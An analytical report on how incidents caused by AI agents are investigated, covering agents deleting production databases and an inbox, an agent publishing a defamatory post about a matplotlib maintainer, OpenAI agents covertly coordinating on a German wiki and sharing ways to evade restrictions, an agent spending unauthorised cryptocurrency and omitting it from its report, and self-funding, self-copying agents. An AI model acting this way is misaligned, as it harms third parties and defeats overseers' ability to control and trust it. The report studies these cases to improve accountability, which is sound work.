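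The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, with innocent explanations less plausible. The researchers merged duplicates among the 895 posts that scored at least 5, which left 698 separate incidents.

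To check the model's scoring, two people rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This suggests that the model applied the scale much as a person would, but neither its scores nor the raters' could establish whether a post was accurate, because both were based on the post alone.

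Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during this period, so the increase may reflect more people using agents, more people reporting problems, or agents misbehaving more often. The researchers could not calculate an incident rate because they did not know how many sessions had gone without problems.

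The count is also broader than the word "scheming" suggests. It includes behaviour that was misaligned but not covert, and the inbox deletion is among the examples of misalignment. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score. The highest-scoring incident involved an agent that published an attack on a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts cannot establish the mechanism behind a behaviour. Yue's screenshots show that she told the agent to stop, but not whether it had lost her original instruction or was pursuing a goal of its own. Finding out would require the agent's full inputs. Screenshots can also be fake or leave out important context. The monitoring is most useful for finding cases that deserve a closer look, including many that the AI Incident Database missed.

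### Three cases with no published investigation

AI Investigations has published case files on the Replit deletion, the inbox deletion and the matplotlib incident. In all three cases, according to the site, "no formal investigation was conducted or published".

The files illustrate how an incident can become famous without anyone establishing its cause, but they can't show how often this happens. The site's only maintainer chose the cases and used only public information. Even if the three cases had been a random sample, finding this in all of them would be compatible with a true share as low as 44% (the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval). The site's wording also combines the claim that nobody investigated with the claim that nobody published a result. Replit may have investigated internally, and outsiders can say only that they have found no published result.

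Other incidents have since received more scrutiny. METR helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* notes that Australia's government began its own inquiry in September 2026, after one of OpenAI's agents got into official health portals.

Larger collections of incidents don't yet establish how often formal investigations happen. *The Agent Incident Registry* contains 92 safety failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm, but each entry needs only a source and a supporting quotation. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, only 29 of the 199 incidents eligible for reconstruction relied on news alone. The others had a more detailed source, but that could be a victim's own account, and 89 of the 199 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated themselves. To count the formal investigations, someone would have to check each incident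 for a mandate, a stated method, access to evidence and a reviewable finding.

### When is a post-mortem enough?

Most small incidents probably don't need a formal investigation. Lemkin got his data back, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harms in their collection were minor or easy to reverse. AIChE reserves full root cause analysis for serious events. An inquiry as long as the NTSB's would be hard to justify for an incident that affected only one person's inbox.

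A good post-mortem can often identify a useful fix much sooner than a formal investigation. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes two examples, using accounts by the people involved. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club used an outdated record of the company's cloud systems and deleted its production database and automated snapshots. Amazon's support team restored the data a day later from an internal snapshot.

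In the PocketOS case, the agent had found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups and changed its system to delay deletions. That delay helps whether the agent misunderstood its task or knowingly exceeded it, so Railway could reduce the risk without finding out which had happened.

For other people to rely on a post-mortem, it has to contain more than an apology and a list of fixes. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) sets out the evidence an insurer would want in the Replit case: prompts, execution traces, database operations, the state of the rollback system, the agent's outputs and any human approvals. A post-mortem that also explains the cause should include:

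- a timeline with timestamps from systems the agent could not alter;
- the model version, the agent's permissions and the instructions that actually reached the model, including any compacted summary;
- the evidence for the proposed cause, with the alternatives considered and the result of any reruns;
- a clear separation between recorded facts, the writer's inferences and the agent's own statements;
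- the extent of the damage, how much of the data people recovered and who confirmed it;
- the records that are missing, and why;
- each fix, with a test showing that it prevents a repeat.

The writer can remove private information but should keep the originals long enough for someone else to check them. The UK's AI Security Institute published a full technical report after agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations in July 2026 (AISI, *Incident Report*).

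A post-mortem is less suitable when its author may be responsible for serious harm to someone else. Yue was both the deployer and the person harmed, so she could decide for herself how much explanation she needed. If a company's agent destroyed a stranger's records, the stranger would have to trust the company's account and would have good reason to want an independent investigator.

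## What happened when an agent's deployer was unknown?

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh's character. Shambaugh didn't know who had deployed it, so he didn't know whom to ask for an explanation, as he would have if the agent had been a company's. The incident scored highest in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's search for scheming. No outside body investigated it, so Shambaugh gathered the evidence himself and set it out in four blog posts.

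### A rejected contribution

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a chart-drawing library for the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes proposed by outsiders go into the code. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that AI coding agents had been producing so many poor proposals that matplotlib began requiring every proposal to involve a human who understood the code.

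On Tuesday 10 February Shambaugh rejected a proposal from an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the website where programmers share and review code. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the case that week, describes the proposal as a minor speed improvement, submitted in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had written up the task to give new programmers practice, although this took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

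The agent replied with a link to a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. The agent had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the web for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It later published an apology and kept proposing changes to other projects.

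Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

### What 59 hours of activity could show

Shambaugh could see the agent's public posts but did not know its instructions, its model or who had deployed it. He asked the deployer to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and asked readers to analyze when the account had been active. A reader called Robert Lehmann showed him how to do this. Shambaugh then collected fuller data and published it for others to check.

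The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept up this activity by hand, so the pattern is good evidence that software was running the account.

The agent's GitHub activity is much weaker evidence about who decided on the attack. GitHub records what an account does in public, whereas people usually give OpenClaw agents their instructions through a private chat. A single message from the deployer on the first night would not appear in the data. Eight hours after Tuesday evening is early Wednesday morning, when a deployer in the same time zone would probably have been asleep, but the deployer's location isn't public. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but concluded that the plot mostly reflected when American users were awake, because the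 agent spent much of its time responding to other people.

Publicity soon contaminated the evidence. Two commenters on Shambaugh's third post reported that people had filled the agent's pages with text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue, and one also mentioned many prompt injection attempts. Several chatbots had stopped while researching the case for Shambaugh, which he had attributed to the sensitivity of the subject. The planted text is at least as good an explanation for Claude. Strangers may also have influenced anything the agent wrote after the story spread.

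Shambaugh required anyone who claimed to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which a hoaxer could not do. Passing this test would prove that the person controlled the account, but not who had thought of the attack.

### The deployer comes forward

About six days after the attack, the deployer sent an anonymous message, which Shambaugh published in part. They called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and they said their own messages were usually five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a maintainer's comment, they typically replied "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer also posted on the agent's blog, which suggests they controlled the agent.

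The most useful thing they supplied was SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. It prohibited being offensive or leaking private information, and added that "Everything else is fair game." The file was written in plain English and contained no jailbreak, the kind of elaborate prompt people use to get around a model's safety training.

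The file makes it more plausible that the agent attacked unprompted, because an agent playing this character might well treat a rejection as an insult and respond in public. It also suggests that a deployer can create this risk without meaning any harm.

The file's value as evidence depends on whether the agent was using it on 11 February. The agent also published a copy, which matches except that it lacks the last several lines. The match is only modest evidence that the agent was using this file, because the deployer controlled both the agent and the blog. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history but received a single version. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the deployer didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared.

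Other important claims rest on the deployer's word alone. The deployer said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication, and had told the agent to "act more professional" only after people complained. The denial is also unclear, because one clause reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", between two others that deny involvement. A "not" is probably missing, and Shambaugh read it that way, but an investigator would want to ask the deployer what they meant.

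The deployer also said they had switched between models from several vendors, so that no single company saw everything the agent did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* repeats this as fact, although no vendor has confirmed it. If it is true, even a willing vendor could have supplied only part of the record, and it would have been hard to know which vendor to ask about the hours before the attack.

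Better evidence probably existed when the message arrived. The session transcript should have been on the deployer's virtual machine, and vendors on standard terms would still have had their copies of the requests. Comparing the transcript with those copies could have exposed any editing of the transcript. Shambaugh had only GitHub's activity logs. He asked the deployer to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account, which then became inactive.

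### Did anyone order the attack?

In his fourth post, Shambaugh compares three explanations and gives his odds for each. He considers an autonomous attack the most likely. In that case, the deployer may have written the agent's combative persona, or the agent may have developed it by editing its own file. Spelling mistakes in some lines suggest a human author, while other lines look machine-written. He thinks a mixture of the two is most likely.

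| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | Activity around the clock; research and writing too fast for a person; the persona file; the deployer's denial | Nobody has verified the file or the denial |
| The deployer ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The deployer could message the agent throughout, stayed anonymous and waited six days to come forward | No record of such an order has emerged |
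| A person wrote the attack, or prompted a chatbot to write it, while posing as an agent | 5% | No known precedent for such an attack by an agent; a study's estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social platform for agents | The 59 hours of regular activity |

These are personal estimates, not calculations. Shambaugh sets out evidence against his preferred explanation, which makes his reasoning easier to check. But he had already judged in his first post, before he had the activity data or the persona file, that probably no human was telling the agent to carry out the attack. In the summaries that open all four posts, he says the agent acted "autonomously", even though in the last post he leaves a one in four chance that a person ordered, approved or wrote the attack.

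Most of his evidence counts against a human impostor but does little to show whether the agent acted on its own or was told to attack. An agent told to attack Shambaugh would have worked just as fast, kept the same hours and written in the same machine-like style. He notes that the agent's posts use straight apostrophes and the deployer's message uses curly ones. This helps to show that the deployer did not write the posts, but that would also be true if the deployer had ordered the attack in one line.

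Shambaugh counts the deployer's coming forward as evidence that the agent attacked on its own, and he counts the six-day delay as evidence that it was ordered to. The agent commented that its deployer had corrected it only after the incident, but it also appeared to claim in that comment that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment.

Shambaugh's odds of nearly four to one that the agent attacked autonomously rather than on orders therefore depend heavily on the persona file, the deployer's denial and the lack of an obvious motive. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, which could have given the deployer a reason to stage the attack, but Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists more likely created the coin. A reader could reasonably judge an autonomous attack and an ordered one to be much closer in likelihood.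 Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a short post on a security expert's blog, argued that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

Researchers could learn a little more about whether the agent acted on its own by giving an OpenClaw agent the published persona file, rejecting its code many times and counting how often it attacks the maintainer unprompted. Even occasional attacks would make it more credible that the original agent acted on its own. Consistently polite responses would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because nobody knows which model the agent was using that night.

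Shambaugh believes it matters less than people think whether a person ordered the attack, since personalised harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. One reader replied that blurring the human's role lets people pass off deliberate harm as an innocent error. Shambaugh has a point about the wider threat, but the reader is right about this incident. If someone ordered the attack, it was harassment by a person using a tool. If the agent acted unprompted, that would be a reason to change how OpenClaw agents handle rejection and whether they can publish without approval.

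### Invented quotations and an unknown deployer

The technology site Ars Technica covered the case without contacting Shambaugh and attributed to him several sentences he had never written. He guessed that a chatbot had made them up after failing to open his blog, which blocks AI tools. Ars Technica admitted that the quotations were AI-generated and withdrew the article, and its senior AI reporter apologised.

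The article could easily have misled an investigator. It appeared in a well-regarded publication, and its plausible quotations supposedly came from the main witness. The retraction caused some confusion too. Its notice said the story "did not meet our standards", and Shambaugh reports that some readers took this to mean the attack itself was in doubt.

The AI Incident Database lists the invented quotations as a separate incident, number 1392, and links it to the entry on the attack, number 1373. That entry gives the alleged deployers as "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun and MJ Rathbun", so the agent appears as one of its own deployers. Shambaugh wrote four of the six attached reports. According to the description, the operator and the model "were not identified", although the fourth post, which contains the deployer's message, is attached. The deployer's name is still unknown, but someone who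 read only the description would not learn that a person had claimed responsibility, supplied a persona file and said the agent used several models.

### Was attribution impossible?

Shambaugh wrote in his first post that finding out whose computer an OpenClaw agent runs on is "impossible" in practice. Nobody has to register to run one, and no central company can look up an agent's owner or switch the agent off. He had good reason to think so at the time, and nothing in his later posts suggests he could have found the deployer without their help.

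Identifying the deployer may still have been possible. The deployer knew the agent was theirs and could demonstrate control of it. Shambaugh later found clues that narrowed down the person's location and demographic, but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. The companies that supplied the agent's accounts and models may also have held identifying records, but nobody is known to have compelled them to look.

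The message linked the agent to someone who controlled its blog, but Shambaugh still had no name to give a court and no independent evidence of what that person had done on the night of the attack. He learned this much only because the deployer chose to write. If they had deleted the virtual machine and stayed silent, he would have had only the GitHub data.

### A message board on a German wiki

A few months later, researchers faced the same question on a larger scale, and this time the suspected deployer was a company. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. It describes how AI agents took over DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Fortune (2026) calls the researchers the Nightingale collective.

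They had gone looking for traces of agents after the attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that they asked Kimi K3, an open-weight model, what kinds of site an agent might be able to write to even if it was supposed only to read the web. The answers included early wikis. Willison gives the main events from their report:

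- 11 May: agents made test edits on another wiki that runs the same software.
- 24 May: they began posting lists of links on DSEWiki.
- 2 June: a human moderator noticed and cleaned up.
- 16 June: activity surged, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- 19 June: agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".
- 22 June: activity fell to zero.
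- 1 and 2 July: a last burst of edits appeared on a different topic.

The agents mostly seem to have helped one another with timed research tasks by leaving answers for later agents to find. Reuters reports that they also exchanged ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise their behaviour. Von Arx told the agency it seemed "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this".

The totals vary with what each source counts. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents chose these names, so the number of names is not a reliable count of agents. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the moderator had also deleted much of the material. The researchers published redacted data because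 the wiki's logs exposed users' network addresses. Willison turned that data into a public, searchable database.

### Linking the edits to OpenAI

The speed of the edits was one sign that agents had made them. In the busiest week, there was an edit every 47 seconds on average, on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Like the 59 hours of GitHub activity, this speed is strong evidence of automation but does little to identify who was responsible.

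For that, the researchers relied on several other clues.

| Clue | Why it suggests OpenAI | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud | OpenAI often runs its systems on Azure | Other Azure customers can run agents there too |
| Agents identified themselves as OpenAI's | Many agents had no obvious reason to make the same false claim | Models can be wrong about their origin, and a person can type any name |
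| OpenAI's own network addresses visited the wiki on 21 June, and activity stopped the next day | Someone able to stop the agents may have noticed them | The visit may have been automated and the timing a coincidence |

The Azure figure is useful evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, but it is far from proof. If OpenAI's agents were almost certain to use Azure, and one in five other organisations capable of running so many agents also used it, the finding would be about five times as likely with OpenAI's agents as with another organisation's. The visit on 21 June, reported by the technology site tbreak, is stronger evidence because it connects the wiki to OpenAI itself rather than to a cloud provider with many customers. Together the clues made a strong circumstantial case, which OpenAI could confirm or refute from its own records.

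By 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged the German wiki but none of the other sites where researchers had found similar messages, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* names OpenAI as an alleged deployer and notes that the company disputed the word "hacking" and complained that it had not reviewed the report before publication.

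Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it, and four said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson said it was false that the legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". That denial is narrow, as Willison observes, and doesn't cover resistance from anyone else or the decision not to tell the public. If OpenAI staff made the visit on 21 June, somebody at the company may have known about the wiki for more than two months. Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly, asked whether the case showed that AI companies need mandatory rather than voluntary requirements.

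### What stayed unknown

The researchers could not establish which evaluation or training task the agents were working on. Reuters reports that OpenAI has not publicly explained how or why its agents came to use outside sites as message boards. It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents that used it, so that later versions had already learned where to find it. Someone with the training records could test this idea, but outsiders don't have them.

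Secondary records also introduced errors. The OECD's monitor has two entries on the case, both with AI-generated summaries. The edits date from 2026, but *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024.

The number of sites also kept growing. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Agents had also exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded their queries for crime data, along with someone's access key. Investigators connected some of these sites to DSEWiki by their matching text, usernames and Azure addresses.

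Such matches can show that the same group of agents probably used two sites, but by 10 September nobody had traced most of the new sites to a company. OpenAI could search its own transcripts for the messages. A match would identify the agents and their task, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI found nothing, outsiders would have to trust that it had searched thoroughly and still had all the relevant transcripts.

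## Why does decentralised deployment break the usual methods?

OpenAI could at least search its own transcripts for the messages on the German wiki. Nobody could run a similar search for MJ Rathbun, whose records were split between a private individual and, by that person's account, several model vendors. This is an example of decentralised deployment, in which many separate, often anonymous people run agents and no organisation holds the full record. As *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out, a company that runs agents as a service sees their inputs and outputs by default. People who run downloaded models, or combine systems from different companies, bypass that source of evidence.

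### One deletion, five deployments

Suppose an agent is looking for new customers for a small business. It finds a charity's password in a public file, logs in to the charity's website and deletes the donor list. The charity notices the next morning. Its server log shows the commands, when they arrived and the network address they came from. They arrived too quickly for a person to have typed them.

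The charity has reported the harm, but an investigator still has to identify the deployer, preserve the records, question the people involved, replay the incident, find the cause and get someone to correct the fault. How many of these steps the investigator can complete depends on who was running the agent.

The easiest case to investigate is one in which a marketing company runs the agent from its own network and keeps full logs. Investigators can trace the network address to the company, which can preserve the transcript, make its staff available and rerun the same version of the agent. The company can also correct the fault everywhere it uses the agent.

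The charity's complaint still matters, because even a company with good records may not notice an incident on its own. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an agent in training that spent test cryptocurrency from someone else's account on 26 June 2026. The coins had no real value, but the agent had no permission to use them, and its final report left out where they came from. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, 91 days later.

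Finding the cause is the hardest step for the marketing company. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) discusses three destructive actions by coding agents, including the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions. Each action is well documented, but no single record shows the rules under which anyone had authorised it. The marketing company's log might likewise show the delete command but not whether the agent had permission to use passwords it found.

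Now suppose an anonymous person runs the agent on a rented server, using a model from one vendor. The charity can see what the agent did but not which vendor served the model. The vendor can see the account and the model calls but not what happened on the charity's website. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) identifies this split as the main obstacle to finding the deployer. The charity can trace the network address to a hosting company and ask it to preserve the server, but the host may refuse to name its customer without a court order. Meanwhile, the vendor may delete its copy of the requests after 30 days.

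If the same person uses several vendors, identifying that person could become slightly easier, because more companies have an account that might lead to a name, but reconstructing the incident becomes harder. One vendor might have the request in which the agent found the password, and another the request in which it decided to delete the list. Investigators would need to obtain both before either expired. They would also have to put the events in order using clocks that may not be synchronised, a problem that Pustozerova and colleagues raise for distributed agents in general. A lone attacker has already combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies, according to Chocron and colleagues.

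A person who runs an open-weight model at home may be no harder to find, since their internet provider may know whose connection the agent used. But no vendor has a copy of the activity log, so that person can edit or delete the only copy. *Right to History* (2026) reports that none of the agent frameworks and control systems it reviews produces a lasting record that outsiders can check for tampering.

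Replay is easier with an open-weight model in one respect, because a vendor can retire a hosted model, while investigators can keep using a downloaded one for years. They still need the original settings and context.

Finally, an agent might keep running after its creator has lost interest in it, by earning money and renting its own servers. Investigators might discover who launched it, but that person couldn't tell them what it had done since and might not be able to stop it. If the agent had copied itself, correcting one copy would leave the others unchanged.

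| Deployment | First step likely to fail | Why | Next difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with full logs | Causal finding | The log may not show who authorised the action or why the agent took it | Correction, if the company misjudges the cause |
| Anonymous person, one vendor | Identification | The victim sees the conduct and the vendor sees the account | Preservation, if the search takes more than 30 days |
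| Anonymous person, several vendors | Identification | The same split, with more companies to ask | Preservation and replay, because each vendor has only part of the record |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Identification if the person hid their connection, otherwise preservation | No vendor has an account or logs, and the deployer holds the only transcript | Causal finding |
| Self-funding agent with no controller | Identification | Nobody currently runs it | Questioning and correction |

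*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that other companies could keep some of the missing records. Cloud companies could ask customers who run very large numbers of agents to keep logs. Websites and payment services could refuse agents that don't carry an identifier linked to someone responsible. Neither measure would have helped the charity much, because one small agent doesn't stand out in a data centre and an agent with a valid password can pass for a member of staff. Monitoring cloud customers would also seriously reduce privacy, because a handful of companies provide most cloud computing and serve much of society.

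### Three meanings of "no methodology"

Someone who says there is no methodology for investigating these incidents could mean any of three things:

- nobody has the duty or the power to investigate;
- investigators can't get the evidence;
- no accepted procedure exists, even for investigators who have the evidence.

| Deployment | Is a duty or power missing? | Is the evidence out of reach? | Is an accepted procedure missing? |
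|---|---|---|---|
| Company with full logs | Partly, since legal duties cover only some products and harms | Not for the company, but outsiders need consent or legal powers | Yes |
| Anonymous person, one vendor | Mostly, since police can pursue a crime but nobody has to explain the agent's behaviour | Partly, and more so once the vendor deletes its logs | Yes |
| Anonymous person, several vendors | Mostly, for the same reason | Partly, with the rest in fragments | Yes |
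| Self-hosted open-weight model | Mostly, for the same reason | Yes, unless the deployer cooperates or police seize the computer in time | Yes |
| Self-funding agent with no controller | In practice yes, since there is no current deployer to compel | Partly, though hosting companies and payment records may hold some | Yes |

Breaking into a website is a crime in most countries, so police could investigate the charity's case whoever ran the agent. But they would mainly want to know who broke the law, and they could close the case without learning why the agent used the password. Sidhu and colleagues note that regulations and standards give the main responsibility for monitoring AI to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy it, but a hobbyist with a rented server has no monitoring team.

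The lack of an accepted procedure affects all five deployments, so decentralisation can't be its cause. Ezell and colleagues describe developers' internal analysis methods as mostly non-public and unstandardised, with no outside validation. Pustozerova and colleagues find no security reporting standard for agents and no agreement on what the reports are for. A report meant to help engineers reproduce a failure needs exact settings and inputs, while one meant for a court also needs proof that nobody altered the records.

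Investigators can follow procedures in Ezell and colleagues' framework, Dehghantanha and Homayoun's forensic workflow and AI Investigations' draft guides. But they lack a procedure that people have tested on a range of real incidents and that regulators and courts accept. Decentralised deployment adds a separate problem because it removes the evidence that any such procedure would need.

### Is the problem only one of capacity?

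Chocron and colleagues make a good case that decentralised deployment disrupts the usual methods less than it seems to. They argue that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, because agents use many of the same accounts, networks and services. Investigators can combine platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders to trace a harmful act to the person responsible. The obstacle is "throughput, not feasibility", because each incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can resolve them.

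They cite the CVE list of software flaws as an example of manual work falling behind. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog kept growing and it had to start prioritising by risk. The comparison is only suggestive, because documenting a software flaw is a different job from identifying a person. They also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include specialised agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Most of those agents would belong to companies that are easy to find, so the forecast is a reason to expect more incidents but not necessarily more unknown deployers.

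Their argument is harder to sustain for self-hosted models. They propose that an authority plant distinctive text for an agent to read and that a vendor search its logs for that text, but this doesn't cover models that people run themselves. Police can still investigate these cases by tracing a home connection and seizing the computer. But extra staff can't recover a transcript that the owner has thoroughly erased, or a context window that the software never saved, so investigators may be able to identify who deployed the agent but not what caused the incident.

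Speed matters more in cross-border cases. Suppose the charity is in Ireland, the hosting company in Germany, the vendor in the United States and the deployer in Brazil. Investigators might need a separate legal request in each country, and if the American one took more than 30 days, the vendor's copy could already be gone, which could make the case impossible to solve. Longer retention would help, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the six months that EU law requires for high-risk systems may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. They also regard the legal treatment of agents that operate across several jurisdictions as an open question.

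Small harms raise the question of cost. If tracing a deployer costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, a victim who could then recover a loss *L* comes out ahead on average only if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If an investigation cost €10,000 and had a 60% chance of success, it would be worthwhile only if the loss exceeded about €16,700. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. If such an agent cost 500 online shops €100 each, the total loss of €50,000 could justify an investigation, but no single shop would have reason to start one. Faster investigation would help only if someone also had the job of combining the complaints.

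Chocron and colleagues' argument is convincing about identifying who deployed an agent, at least when the harm is serious and a vendor has kept its logs. It is weaker about why the agent acted as it did, because knowing who holds the account doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. MJ Rathbun's deployer came forward, but outsiders still couldn't establish whether anyone had ordered the attack.

### Agents that pay for themselves

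The self-funding agent in the charity example remains largely hypothetical. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper dated April, define a self-sovereign agent by four conditions:

- operational independence: it carries out tasks and uses tools without real-time human oversight;
- resource autonomy: it acquires and spends enough money or computing power to keep running without a fixed human sponsor;
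- persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down;
- adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as circumstances change.

They express two of these conditions as inequalities. An agent can fund itself if its expected revenue *R* over some period at least covers its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model calls) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transaction fees) + *C*(failures and retries).

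A group of copies can persist if the agent launches working copies faster than others shut them down. If the agent launches three a day and hosting companies remove two, the group grows by one a day. If the companies remove five a day, the group dies out.

Developers have demonstrated several of the necessary parts, including software that can hold cryptocurrency, pay for services and set up new servers. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a claim by the AI company MiniMax that one of its models can run for about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. The two figures come from different systems, but they suggest that an agent like this might have little left for hosting, fees and mistakes.

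Nobody has shown that an agent can stay profitable for long without human help. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark based on freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Newer models may do better, but Qu and colleagues find no comprehensive benchmark that measures both an agent's revenue and its costs. Agents that modify themselves can also lose abilities they already had. Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility, but acknowledge the "current absence" of complete ones.

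Well-known examples of seemingly autonomous AI agents turn out to have human controllers or vendors behind them. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (Lazar, 2024) describes Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became a cryptocurrency millionaire in October 2024. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, filtered out racist posts and chose which messages it answered. In February 2026 a developer called Sigil Wen announced an AI that funded, improved and copied itself without human intervention. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports the announcement but no independent test of the claim. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that such supposedly sovereign agents depend on models run by centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

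His objection is useful to investigators, because a vendor could log the agent's requests and cut it off. But some services accept cryptocurrency, so a vendor might have the logs without a verified name.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the four conditions either. ITWeb notes that they earned nothing, held no funds and ran on machines that somebody else paid for. MJ Rathbun had a deployer who could send it messages and shut it down. ITWeb still argues that only a few purchasing decisions separate today's agents from self-sovereign ones. This seems to understate the difference, because a company can buy servers and payment tools for an agent, but not the ability to make a reliable profit or to modify itself without breaking.

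If such agents do appear, they will be a problem for any law that depends on finding the deployer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that people usually hold a machine's operator responsible, which doesn't work if there is no human operator. Qu and colleagues suggest letting courts freeze or seize an agent's funds, and perhaps giving it a limited legal status so that they could fine it or require it to carry insurance. People who enabled or profited from the agent would remain liable. They acknowledge that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. A court would probably have to intervene where the agent spends its money or converts it into ordinary currency.

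Investigators might also be able to trace the first self-sovereign agents to a person by following payments. Qu and colleagues expect early agents to share a wallet with their developers or pay them part of the profits, because this gives developers a reason to build them. These agents could therefore be easier to trace than the definition implies.

### Can open-source maintainers correct a fault?

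Most people who run agents don't write the software. Many use the same open-source scaffolding, such as OpenClaw, so a single fault in it can cause similar incidents on computers with nothing else in common. The maintainers can fix the code, but they don't run the agents and usually have no legal duty to follow up on incidents.

Maintainers can receive a finding if someone sends it to them. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer diagnostic information, as many software projects already do. This could include the agent's permissions, its account settings and the software libraries on the user's computer. A full transcript would be more useful but could contain private emails and passwords. Someone whose agent has harmed a stranger also has a reason not to send one. Maintainers are therefore more likely to hear from deployers who were themselves harmed, as Summer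 Yue was.

Suppose investigators in the charity's case found that the scaffolding let the agent use any password it came across. The maintainers could make the agent ask the deployer for approval first, test the change with several models and publish a new version. Because the code is public, outsiders could check the fault and the fix, which they couldn't do with Microsoft's Copilot after EchoLeak. But the maintainers couldn't force anyone to install the update, and a deployer could remove the approval step. The maintainers also wouldn't know how many agents were running, so they could show that the fix worked in tests but not how far it had reduced incidents.

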